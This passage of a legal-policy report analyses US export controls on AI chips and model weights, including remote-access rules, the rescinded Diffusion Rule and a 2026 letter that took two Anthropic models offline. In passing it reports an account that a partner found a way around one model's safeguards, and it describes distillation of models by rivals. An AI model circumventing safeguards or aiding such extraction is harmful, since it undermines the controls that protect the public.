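| Data centers above 12,000,000 TPP for restricted companies | Supplier, or operator after a change of use | Obtain a license | Licensing |
| Customer checks | Supplier, with information from the data center | Collect records and be able to show them to BIS | Tracking |
| Recommender systems | Supplier | Report to BIS | Tracking |
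| Shipments to the five countries | Supplier | Obtain a license | Licensing |
| Shipments there to US-headquartered recipients | Supplier | Report monthly | Tracking |

The rule also makes it harder for chip factories outside China to produce advanced chips for Chinese designers. Without that change, a company unable to rent American chips could have designed its own and had them made abroad.

### How much computing power the threshold represents

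BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For an H100 working on 16-bit numbers, that is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832. It therefore takes 758 H100s to reach the threshold of 12,000,000. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s are enough, or five server racks of 72 chips each.

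To work out how long 758 H100s would need to train a frontier model, divide the threshold by 16. The result is 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17, operations a second. At that speed, 10^26 operations would take:

10^26 ÷ (7.5 × 10^17) ≈ 133 million seconds, or about 4.2 years.

At a realistic 40% utilization instead of full speed, the run would take about 10.6 years. Using 8-bit numbers would halve the time, but it would still be more than five years. No developer would train a frontier model this way, because the model would be obsolete long before it was finished.

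The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is therefore far too low to be aimed only at frontier training. The reporting rule that BIS proposed in 2024 would have covered clusters of about 101,000 H100s, 133 times the new threshold. The AI Diffusion Rule let a customer import 26,900,000 TPP a year without a license, more than twice the new threshold. The new threshold also covers a Chinese company that rents a few racks to adapt an existing model or run one for its customers. The rule is aimed at China's total supply of advanced computing power, whatever companies use it for.

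### Doubts about the legal basis

BIS issued the rule under ECRA, so it didn't need an emergency declaration. As BIS explains in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), that act authorizes it to regulate exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and to act without taking public comments first. These powers clearly cover shipping a chip to Malaysia, but it is less clear whether they cover the owner renting time on the chip to someone new once it is there.

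BIS's theory that a change of use is itself a transfer is meant to close this gap. WilmerHale doubts whether ECRA supports every part of the rule. BIS had previously urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The House passed the bill in January 2026, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, but it has not become law. A challenger could cite BIS's request as evidence that BIS thought it lacked the power. The government could reply that an agency may ask Congress to confirm a power it already has. It would also have a stronger case for the licenses for new shipments than for the duties on operators that already hold the chips.

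Diplomacy could end the rule before a court does. China's Foreign Ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two countries and threatened to respond. BIS can withdraw controls as quickly as it imposes them. It suspended a rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies in November 2025, and a year later extended the suspension to January 10, 2027.

### Computing power inside the United States

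The November rule doesn't cover data centers in the United States, because a chip installed there has not been exported. National Law Review points out that section 744.24 therefore does not apply when a Chinese company rents chips in an American facility. The 2024 proposal would have required the American provider to verify the customer's identity and report a large training run. Finalizing the proposal would close much of this gap, and IEEPA is a natural legal basis because the customer is foreign.

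Requiring cloud providers to report their foreign customers would not help track an American developer that trains on its own chips at home, since the developer is not foreign and has no cloud provider. The closest the government came to tracking such a company's hardware was the 2024 reporting proposal under the DPA, which would have required the owners of very large clusters to notify BIS. Today, if an American developer has advanced chips shipped to its data center in Malaysia, BIS receives a report of the product and quantity within about a month, but no comparable rule requires anyone to tell BIS when the developer installs the same chips in Texas.

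## Licensing model weights by export rule

An export control on model weights can require anyone sending a finished model abroad to get a license first, whereas chip controls limit what a developer can build. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has issued one public rule controlling model weights, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. No developer ever had to apply for a license under it, but BIS could issue a similar rule under the same statute.

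### How a public control works

An exporter first has to check whether the EAR covers the item. According to an article on Mondaq, a legal news site, the regulations apply to items of US origin, items exported from the United States, foreign-made items with more than a minimal share of US content, and some foreign-made items produced directly with US technology or equipment. They cover a model that an American company trains in the United States unless the company publishes the weights.

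The exporter then looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a five-character code. The Diffusion Rule created entry 4E091 for model weights, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. An exporter who is unsure can ask BIS to classify the item. Items that match no entry are labeled EAR99, and most of them can be exported to most countries without a license.

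Each entry lists reasons for control, such as regional stability or anti-terrorism, and these determine which destinations require a license. The recipient and intended use also matter, since even an EAR99 item needs a license if it is going to certain blacklisted companies. Some exporters can rely on a license exception, a standing permission with conditions.

If no exception applies, the exporter applies online to BIS for a license. BIS consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, and normally has 90 days to decide the case or refer it to the President. The regulations specify whether BIS reviews each type of application with a presumption of approval, with a presumption of denial, or case by case. BIS can still grant a license under a presumption of denial, but the applicant has to give it a good reason to do so.

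Anyone who willfully exports without a required license risks up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. BIS can impose a civil penalty without proving intent.

### What counts as exporting a model

Copying weights from a server in Virginia to one in Frankfurt is an export, even if the same company owns both servers. Sending them on from Germany to Poland is a reexport, and giving them to another company inside Germany is an in-country transfer. A control on weights can require a license for all three.

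A company can also export weights without sending them abroad. If it releases controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States, the regulations treat the release as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Permanent residents and refugees don't count as foreign persons for this purpose, but an engineer on a work visa does.

Under the deemed export rule, AI developers could have needed licenses to give their many foreign engineers access to controlled weights. The Diffusion Rule avoided this by exempting permanent, regular employees of companies headquartered in the United States or 18 listed partner countries. A visiting researcher or short-term contractor could still have needed a license. A future rule could narrow the exemption, for example by requiring a license for foreign staff to access the most dangerous models. Such a requirement is probably as close as export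 law comes to licensing internal use, but it would depend on the nationality of the staff rather than the danger of the model.

Foreign staff can also cause a deemed export by using a model, according to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*. An unreleased model may lack the public version's safeguards, so an employee could obtain controlled technical information from its answers. The article recommends technology control plans, which universities and defense contractors already use. For an AI developer, such a plan would include logs of internal use, staff screening and limits on digital access. A regulator could use the plan's records in an investigation, but the developer would not routinely have to file them.

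Weights made abroad can fall under the EAR through a foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign goods made directly with certain US technology or equipment. The Diffusion Rule effectively treated a data center as a factory and the weights as its product. If a French company had used controlled Nvidia chips in France to train a sufficiently large closed model, the EAR would have covered the weights, and the company would have needed a license or an exception to send them to India. Fine-tuning the model afterwards on chips outside the regulations would not have removed that requirement.

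### The control in the AI Diffusion Rule

Entry 4E091 covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. BIS used the number of operations as a proxy for capability because, for a given design, more computing power generally produces a better model. BIS thought controlling the weights of models below the threshold would be ineffective because those weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models.

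The count included fine-tuning as well as the main training run, but not the work of collecting and preparing data. BIS illustrated the arithmetic with a simple model in which every parameter processes every piece of data. Calculating an answer takes two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes another four. For *N* parameters and *D* pieces of data:

operations = 6 × *N* × *D*

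BIS also anticipated that developers could avoid the threshold by training a small model on the answers of a large one. If more than 10% of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to count the operations that produced the data. If that model was closed, the developer also had to count the operations used to train it. A model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations, mostly on unpublished answers from a closed model that took 8 × 10^25 to train, would count as at least 1.2 × 10^26.

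The license requirement applied to every destination, including allies. But a license exception covered companies headquartered in the United States or the 18 partners, which included Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and Taiwan. These companies could receive controlled weights without a license anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, provided they stored the weights in a facility that met BIS's security conditions.

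Companies headquartered elsewhere faced a presumption of denial. In the rule's introduction, BIS said it would apply this presumption to every application, but the operative text applied it only to those companies.

The entry had three exclusions:

- **Published weights:** A model whose developer had published the weights was not controlled, however large it was.
- **Closed models behind the best open one:** BIS excluded a closed model if its training took fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model. Exporters could rely on BIS guidance or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS for a classification.
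- **Modified open models:** A company could take a published model, train it further and keep the result closed. The additional training could use up to 2.5 × 10^25 operations, or up to 25% of the number needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher.

### Two models under the test

Suppose that matching the best published model would take 1.1 × 10^26 operations. An American company then trains Aster, an invented closed model with 600 billion parameters, on 35 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). By BIS's formula, the main run takes:

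6 × (6 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^13) = 1.26 × 10^26 operations.

Fine-tuning adds 0.04 × 10^26 operations, for a total of 1.3 × 10^26. This is above both the 10^26 threshold and the 1.1 × 10^26 needed to match the best published model, so 4E091 covers Aster.

A second company builds Birch from a published model that took 9 × 10^25 operations. It adds 2.6 × 10^25 operations and keeps the new weights private. The total of 1.16 × 10^26 is also above both figures. But the limit on additional training is 2.75 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of 1.1 × 10^26, because that is higher than the fixed allowance of 2.5 × 10^25. Birch's additional training is within this limit, so 4E091 does not cover the model, even though its total is only 11% lower than Aster's.

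Whether Aster's developer needs a license depends on who receives the weights:

| Recipient of Aster's weights | Result under the Diffusion Rule |
|---|---|
| The developer's own data center in Japan or Brazil | No license, if the storage meets BIS's security conditions |
| A Brazilian company in Brazil | License, with a presumption of denial |
| The developer's own data center in China | License, with no exception available |
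| A Brazilian citizen on the developer's permanent staff in California | No license |
| An American company in Ohio | No license, because nothing is exported |
| The general public, by free download | No license, because the weights are published |

Aster could also stop being controlled without being changed. If another developer published a model that took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to match, Aster's 1.3 × 10^26 would fall below the new threshold. BIS accepted this result because a hostile user would have no reason to steal a closed model when a better one was free. The control was meant to delay the spread of the newest models, and it would apply only while closed models stayed ahead of open ones.

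### The agency's reasons and the industry's objections

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that weights are the part of a model most worth controlling. A rival can often find or reconstruct a model's design, but needs thousands of advanced chips and several months to train comparable weights. Someone who has the weights can also remove safeguards more easily. BIS gave the example of a terrorist group that obtains a model's weights and permanently has access to the model's full capabilities. Further copying would be hard to stop after a single leak.

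The rule placed no new restrictions on using models through apps or programming interfaces. A Brazilian company that could not get Aster's weights could still have paid to send Aster questions. BIS wanted foreign customers to benefit from American models while the weights stayed in secure places.

Industry groups objected immediately. In FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*, Jason Oxman, head of the Information Technology Industry Council, said the administration had rushed a complex rule without properly consulting those affected. He warned that it could fragment supply chains and discourage the use of American technology. Ned Finkle, a vice president at Nvidia, said the rule would not improve security and would control technology already found in gaming computers.

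These are mainly objections to worldwide licensing of chips, which affects many more sellers and buyers than a control on weights. Finkle's point about gaming computers is not relevant to a closed model trained with 10^26 operations. Oxman's complaint about consultation applies to both parts of the rule, since BIS issued the rule before taking comments.

The threshold is a more serious weakness of the weights control. A developer with efficient methods could train a dangerous model using fewer than 10^26 operations, and a less efficient developer could exceed that number and still produce a mediocre model. BIS acknowledged that better measures of capability might become available and said it would consider them. A new rule could combine the number of operations with the results of capability tests, but exporters would then find it harder to predict whether they needed a license.

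### From non-enforcement to repeal

The Diffusion Rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but exporters had until May 15 to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced the end of the rule. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that BIS said the rule burdened companies and damaged diplomatic relations. BIS also called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler replacement, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

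The announcement left 4E091 in the regulations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains that BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule and said it would formalize the repeal later in the Federal Register. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* reports that, in the meantime, BIS issued three guidance documents on existing controls. One listed warning signs that a buyer might divert advanced chips.

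The formal repeal took another 18 months. The text of the law did not change during that time, so a company that sent controlled weights abroad was relying on a promise not to enforce it. The law firm Pillsbury notes that on November 19, 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, whether the press release was a "rule". Under the Congressional Review Act, agencies must submit rules to Congress before they take effect.

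The November 2026 rule on remote access finally removed 4E091, the control on model weights, and BIS did not replace it. According to Holland & Knight, the rule also removed the foreign direct product rule for weights and the license exception for trusted companies. BIS can still require a license for a named model by letter, as it did in its June 2026 letters to Anthropic, but no entry on the control list now specifically covers frontier models.

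### What a new rule could use

BIS could write a new version of 4E091 and put it into effect without taking comments first. To act before settling on a permanent definition, it could use the 0Y521 series of temporary entries on the control list. The Y is a placeholder for the item type, so software goes under 0D521 and technology under 0E521.

BIS can add an item if the Departments of Defense and State agree and the item either gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage or warrants control for foreign policy reasons. Exporters then need a license to send the item to any country except Canada, and BIS reviews applications case by case. An entry lasts one year. BIS can renew it twice, for a year each time, if the government has asked partner countries to adopt the same control. After that, BIS can renew it only if the Commerce under secretary in charge of BIS finds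 that renewal serves national security or foreign policy.

BIS has already used the series for AI software. In January 2020 it added a type of program that trains neural networks to recognize objects in satellite images and similar data, and later renewed the entry. To cover a frontier model, BIS could describe the weights by the number of operations used to train them, their tested capabilities, or both. Adding such an entry would be faster than designing a full system of exceptions and country lists, but an entry without exceptions could disrupt a developer's work with its own foreign offices and staff.

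Existing end-use controls apply without a new entry on the control list. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, describes "catch-all" rules that cover any item subject to the EAR, even if it is not on the list. An exporter needs a license if it knows that the item will help someone develop, produce or use missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that the item will be used this way, and deliberately avoiding the facts does not excuse an exporter.

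Under the existing catch-all rules, a developer needs a license to send its weights to a foreign customer if it knows the customer wants them to design a missile. These rules depend on what the exporter knows about a particular transaction. A test showing that a model could help make a biological weapon doesn't show that a hospital in Brazil will use it that way. The rules therefore cover exports to suspicious customers, but would be a weak basis for requiring a license for every export of a dangerous model.

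Other rules apply to people instead of items, and forbid "US persons" from supporting the same weapons programs without a license, wherever they are and whatever technology they use. The term covers citizens, permanent residents, companies organized under US law and anyone in the United States. Support includes facilitating a shipment or performing a service that helps the program. An American engineer who adapted a published Chinese model for a foreign bioweapons program without a license would break these rules even though the EAR does not cover the model.

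BIS can extend these controls by declaring that a type of activity could contribute to a prohibited use. It did this in October 2022 for Americans supporting the production of advanced chips in China. According to CSET, Congress widened the power in December 2022 to cover support for foreign military, security or intelligence services. BIS could use this power to require licenses for Americans who help train or adapt models for such services in countries of concern. CSET argues that these controls avoid the free speech problem because they regulate what a person does rather than what information is released. That argument is stronger for paid engineering work than for publishing a model or explaining how to use it.

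### Published weights and domestic sales

The EAR does not cover technology or software that is "published", which means available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Weights that anyone can download and share normally qualify. According to Mondaq, this depends on the terms of the model's license, so a free download might not count if the license forbids redistribution.

Because of this exclusion, the Diffusion Rule would have required a developer to get a license to send Aster to one company in Brazil, but not to post it for the whole world. BIS defended the choice by arguing that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being. Small companies had built translation tools with them, and outside researchers could use them to study safety and develop defenses against cyberattacks. BIS also knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations at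 the time, and said the government would keep watching the risks.

Massey (2025), in *AI Foundation Models and National Security*, points out that rules regulating transactions are hard to apply to open-source software because it spreads without a transaction. A license requirement could still apply before the first upload, when the developer holds the only copies. After the upload, BIS could only punish the person who posted the weights.

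BIS could narrow the exclusion because BIS wrote that part of the regulations. It already controls some published encryption software, and since 2020 it has required a license for posting certain files that let a 3D printer or machine tool make a gun. A similar exception for frontier weights would let BIS require a license to publish them openly, but it would revive the free speech dispute that reached the courts over encryption in the 1990s.

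No change to the regulations would turn a purely domestic sale into an export. According to CSET, export controls cannot cover activity that takes place completely within the United States and involves no foreign persons.

However, a company in Ohio that receives Aster's weights would need a license to send controlled weights abroad, and might need one to share them with a foreign engineer. The developer would also break the rules if it sold the weights knowing that the buyer was about to export them illegally. Under the Diffusion Rule, a cloud provider that trained a covered model for the American subsidiary of a company headquartered outside the United States and 18 partner countries was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model. If the customer planned to keep it in the United States, neither the provider nor the customer needed a license.

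## Imposing a license on a named model by letter

An is-informed letter lets BIS impose a license requirement on one company without writing a rule, and the requirement takes effect as soon as the company receives the letter. For years BIS used these letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment. On June 12, 2026, it sent one to Anthropic about two AI models, and that night Anthropic switched both off for all customers worldwide.

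The Commerce Department withdrew the requirement 18 days later, after negotiations and before any court ruled on it. The department can evidently use export law to take a frontier model off the market within hours, but whether doing so is lawful is still in dispute.

### How an is-informed letter works

Part 744 of the EAR contains the catch-all rules on weapons programs and similar rules on military intelligence services. These rules ordinarily depend on what the exporter knows, but several also let BIS notify an exporter that specified exports need a license. BIS can do this if it finds an unacceptable risk that someone will use an item for a restricted purpose or divert it to a restricted user. The notice normally comes from a senior BIS official. An exporter who ignores it faces the usual criminal and civil penalties for exporting without a required license.

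BIS doesn't publish these letters or take comments on them. S&P Global (2026) reports that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2026 that a letter needs no formal approval from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Commerce can therefore impose a license requirement alone, but it must consult those departments when the company applies for a license.

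The August 2022 letter to Nvidia was a conventional use of this power. It covered the A100 and the forthcoming H100, Nvidia's best chips for training AI, because BIS saw a risk of military use in China and Russia. Nvidia told investors within a week that about $400 million of that quarter's sales to China might need a license. In October 2022, BIS issued a public rule that applied similar limits to every supplier. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), private letters about particular buyers often come before broader public restrictions.

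### The controls of June 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* describes Mythos 5 as particularly good at finding software flaws. Anthropic meant it for government bodies and selected companies. Fable 5 was a version for the general public, with safeguards against using it for cybersecurity tasks.

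Anthropic received the letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. Bloomberg News saw a copy, and News Times published its report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter required Anthropic to get a license before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". This included deemed exports, so the requirement covered transfers to engineers on work visas in Anthropic's offices. It would last until BIS revised or rescinded it in another letter.

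Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it was disabling both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available. The company later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that people don't state their nationality when they register and can easily disguise their location. Accurate locations wouldn't have solved the problem, because the letter covered a Brazilian student in Boston as well as one in Brazil.

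Lutnick gave no specific reason for the requirement, and the two sides later gave different accounts. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the account of David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. He said the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

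Anthropic replied that it had seen evidence only of a narrow weakness. The company said the software flaws it exposed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. Kessler told the House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He said the assessment work belonged to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. Without that assessment, outsiders cannot judge which side was right.

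Anthropic's other dispute with the administration added to the suspicion. President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had designated the company a supply chain risk in February and March, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter with 12 questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026). They asked which laws Commerce relied on and what evidence supported its finding. They also asked whether Anthropic had been free to fix the problem first, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and what criteria Commerce would use to lift the requirement. They requested answers by June 26.

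On that date, Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter, which exempted a list of organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list has more than 100 organizations, including large companies and government agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request.

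Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls in a third letter, dated June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

| Letter | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | License for every foreign person, including Anthropic's staff | License for every foreign person, including Anthropic's staff |
| June 26 | No license for listed organizations, their foreign employees or Anthropic's foreign employees | No change |
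| June 30 | No license | No license |

Under the terms Baran (2026) describes in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious activity involving either model, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to reinstate the license requirement if Anthropic failed to do these things or if circumstances changed. Axios reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the department, particularly about access by foreign nationals.

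These commitments go further than the license requirement did. The government would have learned nothing about Anthropic's next model from a license for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the company has now promised to discuss that model's release. The promise isn't a regulation and no statute sets a penalty for breaking it, but Anthropic knows that Commerce can send another letter.

### The two provisions Lutnick cited

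Lutnick based the June 12 letter on one section of ECRA and one section of the EAR. Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA authorizes interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Under the section, these controls include informing a person that a license is required, so Congress expected BIS to use letters.

Section 4817 is a difficult basis for a letter because it provides for controls on technologies that the government has already identified through an interagency process, with public notice and a chance to comment. The four House members asked whether Commerce had gone through this identification process for these models and, if not, why it thought it could skip the process. Kessler testified in July that the letter had no interagency review and needed none. That is a reasonable answer for a letter under Part 744, which requires no such process,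 but a poor one for a letter under section 4817.

It would be a stretch for Commerce to argue that BIS identified two Anthropic models in its November 2018 request for comments on emerging technologies. BIS listed AI among the categories it was considering, but it was asking the public which technologies it should identify, and Anthropic released the models more than seven years later.

The second provision, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, avoids this problem. It lets BIS require a license for specific exports of any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk of a "military-intelligence end use" or "military-intelligence end user". The section concerns the intelligence services of a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick used it to restrict access for foreigners from every country, including Canada and Britain.

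The best defense of a worldwide requirement is that diverted technology usually reaches its destination through another country. A Chinese intelligence officer could use an account opened in Germany, or have someone there pass on the model's answers. According to Semafor, the administration also believed Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), which is otherwise skeptical of the letter, accepts that the models' reported offensive capabilities give the finding of risk some factual basis.

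Even so, the finding has to support the restriction BIS imposes. Mayer Brown calls a license requirement that reaches every foreign person, regardless of country or use, "without precedent" under these provisions. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, adds that Lutnick didn't explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. An ordinary criminal in the United States could also exploit a weakness in a model's safeguards as well as a foreign spy could, and section 744.22 doesn't cover that risk.

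Commerce's later decisions make the original requirement look too broad. Two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick decided that more than 100 organizations could safely give Mythos 5 to their foreign employees. BIS could have limited the first letter to customers it had reason to suspect, as it usually does with chips, though it might have had trouble identifying them by Friday evening.

### Whether a model is "technology"

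The EAR applies to commodities, software and technology. ECRA defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. An engineering drawing of a missile engine qualifies because a manufacturer needs it to build the engine.

Rozenshtein, a law professor who wrote before the letter was public, thought the government's legal framework was at least plausible on its face. He distinguished three things BIS might be trying to control: the weights, the dangerous answers a model can give, and all use of the running model. The weights fit the regulations best. The Harvard Law Review essay agrees that giving someone access to them is probably a release of technology. But customers who send questions to Fable 5 never receive its weights, so a control limited to weights would not have affected them. It would have applied mainly to Anthropic's foreign engineers, some of whom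 the company might have needed to repair the safeguards.

Lutnick's letter covered the models themselves. Mayer Brown notes that this would be the first time Commerce had treated a model, and not just its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Lutnick also didn't identify the other item that a foreign buyer would need the models to develop, produce or use. The regulatory definition of technology includes the word "models", but that wording dates from at least 1996 and can't have been written with AI in mind.

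The EAR already covers some software and equipment for conducting cyberattacks. Rozenshtein argues that if a model gives a user information necessary to develop such a tool, that information is arguably technology, and sending it abroad is an export. On this theory, it doesn't matter whether the whole model counts as technology.

The Harvard Law Review essay raises two objections. First, Lutnick restricted the named models without mentioning particular answers or the controlled items they would help someone make. Second, an answer doesn't exist until someone asks for it, and BIS has said that merely potential access to technology isn't a release. The theory would therefore support a duty to keep certain answers from foreign users, but most of what people ask a chatbot has no connection with controlled items. To justify a complete ban, as Rozenshtein acknowledges, Commerce would have to show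 that Anthropic's filters couldn't separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which was the fact in dispute.

Classifying the models as software wouldn't solve the government's problem either. The deemed export rule covers technology and source code (the version of a program that people write and read) but not object code (the version that a computer runs). If Fable 5 is more like object code, BIS could control a copy sent to Germany but couldn't use the rule to stop a German in California from running it.

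Anthropic might also have argued that Fable 5 was already published and so outside the EAR. This argument is plausible, according to the Harvard Law Review essay, because the company had made the model so widely available. But it seems the weakest of the objections to the letter, since Anthropic had not published the weights or the code and had only let people use the model on its terms.

### Whether using a model is an export

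A foreign customer who uses Fable 5 sends a question to Anthropic's computers and gets an answer. To require a license for this, BIS has to treat the exchange as an export of the model or, if the customer is in the United States, as a "release" of its technology.

BIS had long taken a different view of online software. According to Mayer Brown, its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the provider doesn't transfer technology or source code. Companies widely relied on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent his letter. In a 2016 rule, BIS also explained that a release has to reveal the underlying technology, and that briefly seeing an item doesn't necessarily do so. Someone chatting with Fable 5 doesn't see its weights, source code or design.

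An agency can change its interpretation, and the current opinions already allow some controls. They protect remote access only when it doesn't transfer technology, so an answer containing controlled technical information could still be an export. This again supports controlling particular answers more than it supports controlling every use of the model.

The government's other argument concerns distillation, in which a developer asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek extracted capabilities from its models this way. If enough access lets a rival reproduce much of a model, Commerce could say that providing access amounts to releasing the model. The Harvard Law Review essay responds that BIS doesn't treat giving foreigners object code as a deemed export, even though a skilled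 engineer can often work backward from it, with great effort, to something like the source code. Distillation also takes far more questions than an ordinary customer asks, so it is a reason to restrict bulk access by suspicious accounts but a weak reason to require a license for a lawyer in Toronto.

The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed only the House, would let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power today. Courts usually give limited weight to unenacted bills. The advisory opinions are stronger evidence because BIS wrote them.

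Even under the bill, BIS would have to show that a model is an item subject to the EAR before controlling access to it. The power would cover only foreign users, so a license to serve American customers would need another basis.

BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access to chips attaches its duties to the chips themselves, so BIS doesn't have to claim that a person exports something by letting a foreigner log in. The rule does not rely on the theory behind the Anthropic letter.

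The Harvard Law Review essay finds IEEPA an even weaker basis, even though the Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services in its sanctions on Russia. The act's exemption for informational materials could cover a model's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. An existing emergency order on foreign threats to American communications technology wouldn't help much either, because it was designed for imports.

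The case for the letter is therefore strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, though that part of the letter mattered least to the public. The letter was so powerful because ordinary customers abroad lost access, and the case for applying it to them is the weakest.

### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic complied with the letter and negotiated. It had a strong incentive to do so because it had recently filed confidentially to go public and investors valued it at more than $900 billion. One of its customers brought the challenge.

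Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington, D.C., on June 23. Anthropic was not a party. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion alleged that the directive exceeded ECRA and IEEPA and violated the APA. It also said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was integral to its platform. It asked the court to cancel the directive and block its enforcement while the case was pending. Legion argued that IEEPA's protection for informational materials covered Fable 5, although Lutnick hadn't relied on IEEPA. The APA claim faced an extra obstacle because ECRA exempts BIS from much of that act.

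To sue in federal court, a plaintiff needs standing: a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Lutnick's letter was addressed to Anthropic, so Legion had to show that it caused Legion's own losses. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion is an American company with some Canadian developers working from Canada. The letter directly barred Anthropic from serving those developers without a license. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

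This gave Legion a better claim to standing than most American customers had. If all its developers had been US citizens, the government could have argued that the letter left Anthropic free to serve them and that the company chose to shut everyone out. Legion could have replied that Commerce should have foreseen the shutdown, because Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users. Courts sometimes accept that kind of argument, but it adds a step that Legion didn't need.

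Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the firm that represented Legion, reported the dismissal on July 31. If Legion had continued, the government would probably have argued that nothing was left for the court to decide. Legion could have answered that Commerce had expressly reserved the right to reimpose the controls. The suit ended without a ruling on any of the legal questions, so a company that wanted to challenge a similar letter would have to litigate them from the beginning.

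### Letters as a form of licensing

An is-informed letter is the fastest licensing tool the government has for a finished model. Anthropic's models were offline within hours of the letter, on the third day after their launch. Restoring access was also quicker than getting an ordinary license, as the whole dispute lasted a fifth of the 90 days that BIS normally has for an application. Lutnick restored access by writing new letters, so the application process he had set out for Anthropic played no visible part in the outcome.

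Because BIS sends these letters privately, people who depend on a model may learn of the restriction only when the model stops working. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, lost access to the two models while it was evaluating them. Other developers also need to know what BIS objects to so they can avoid it. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of writing rules that apply equally to everyone.

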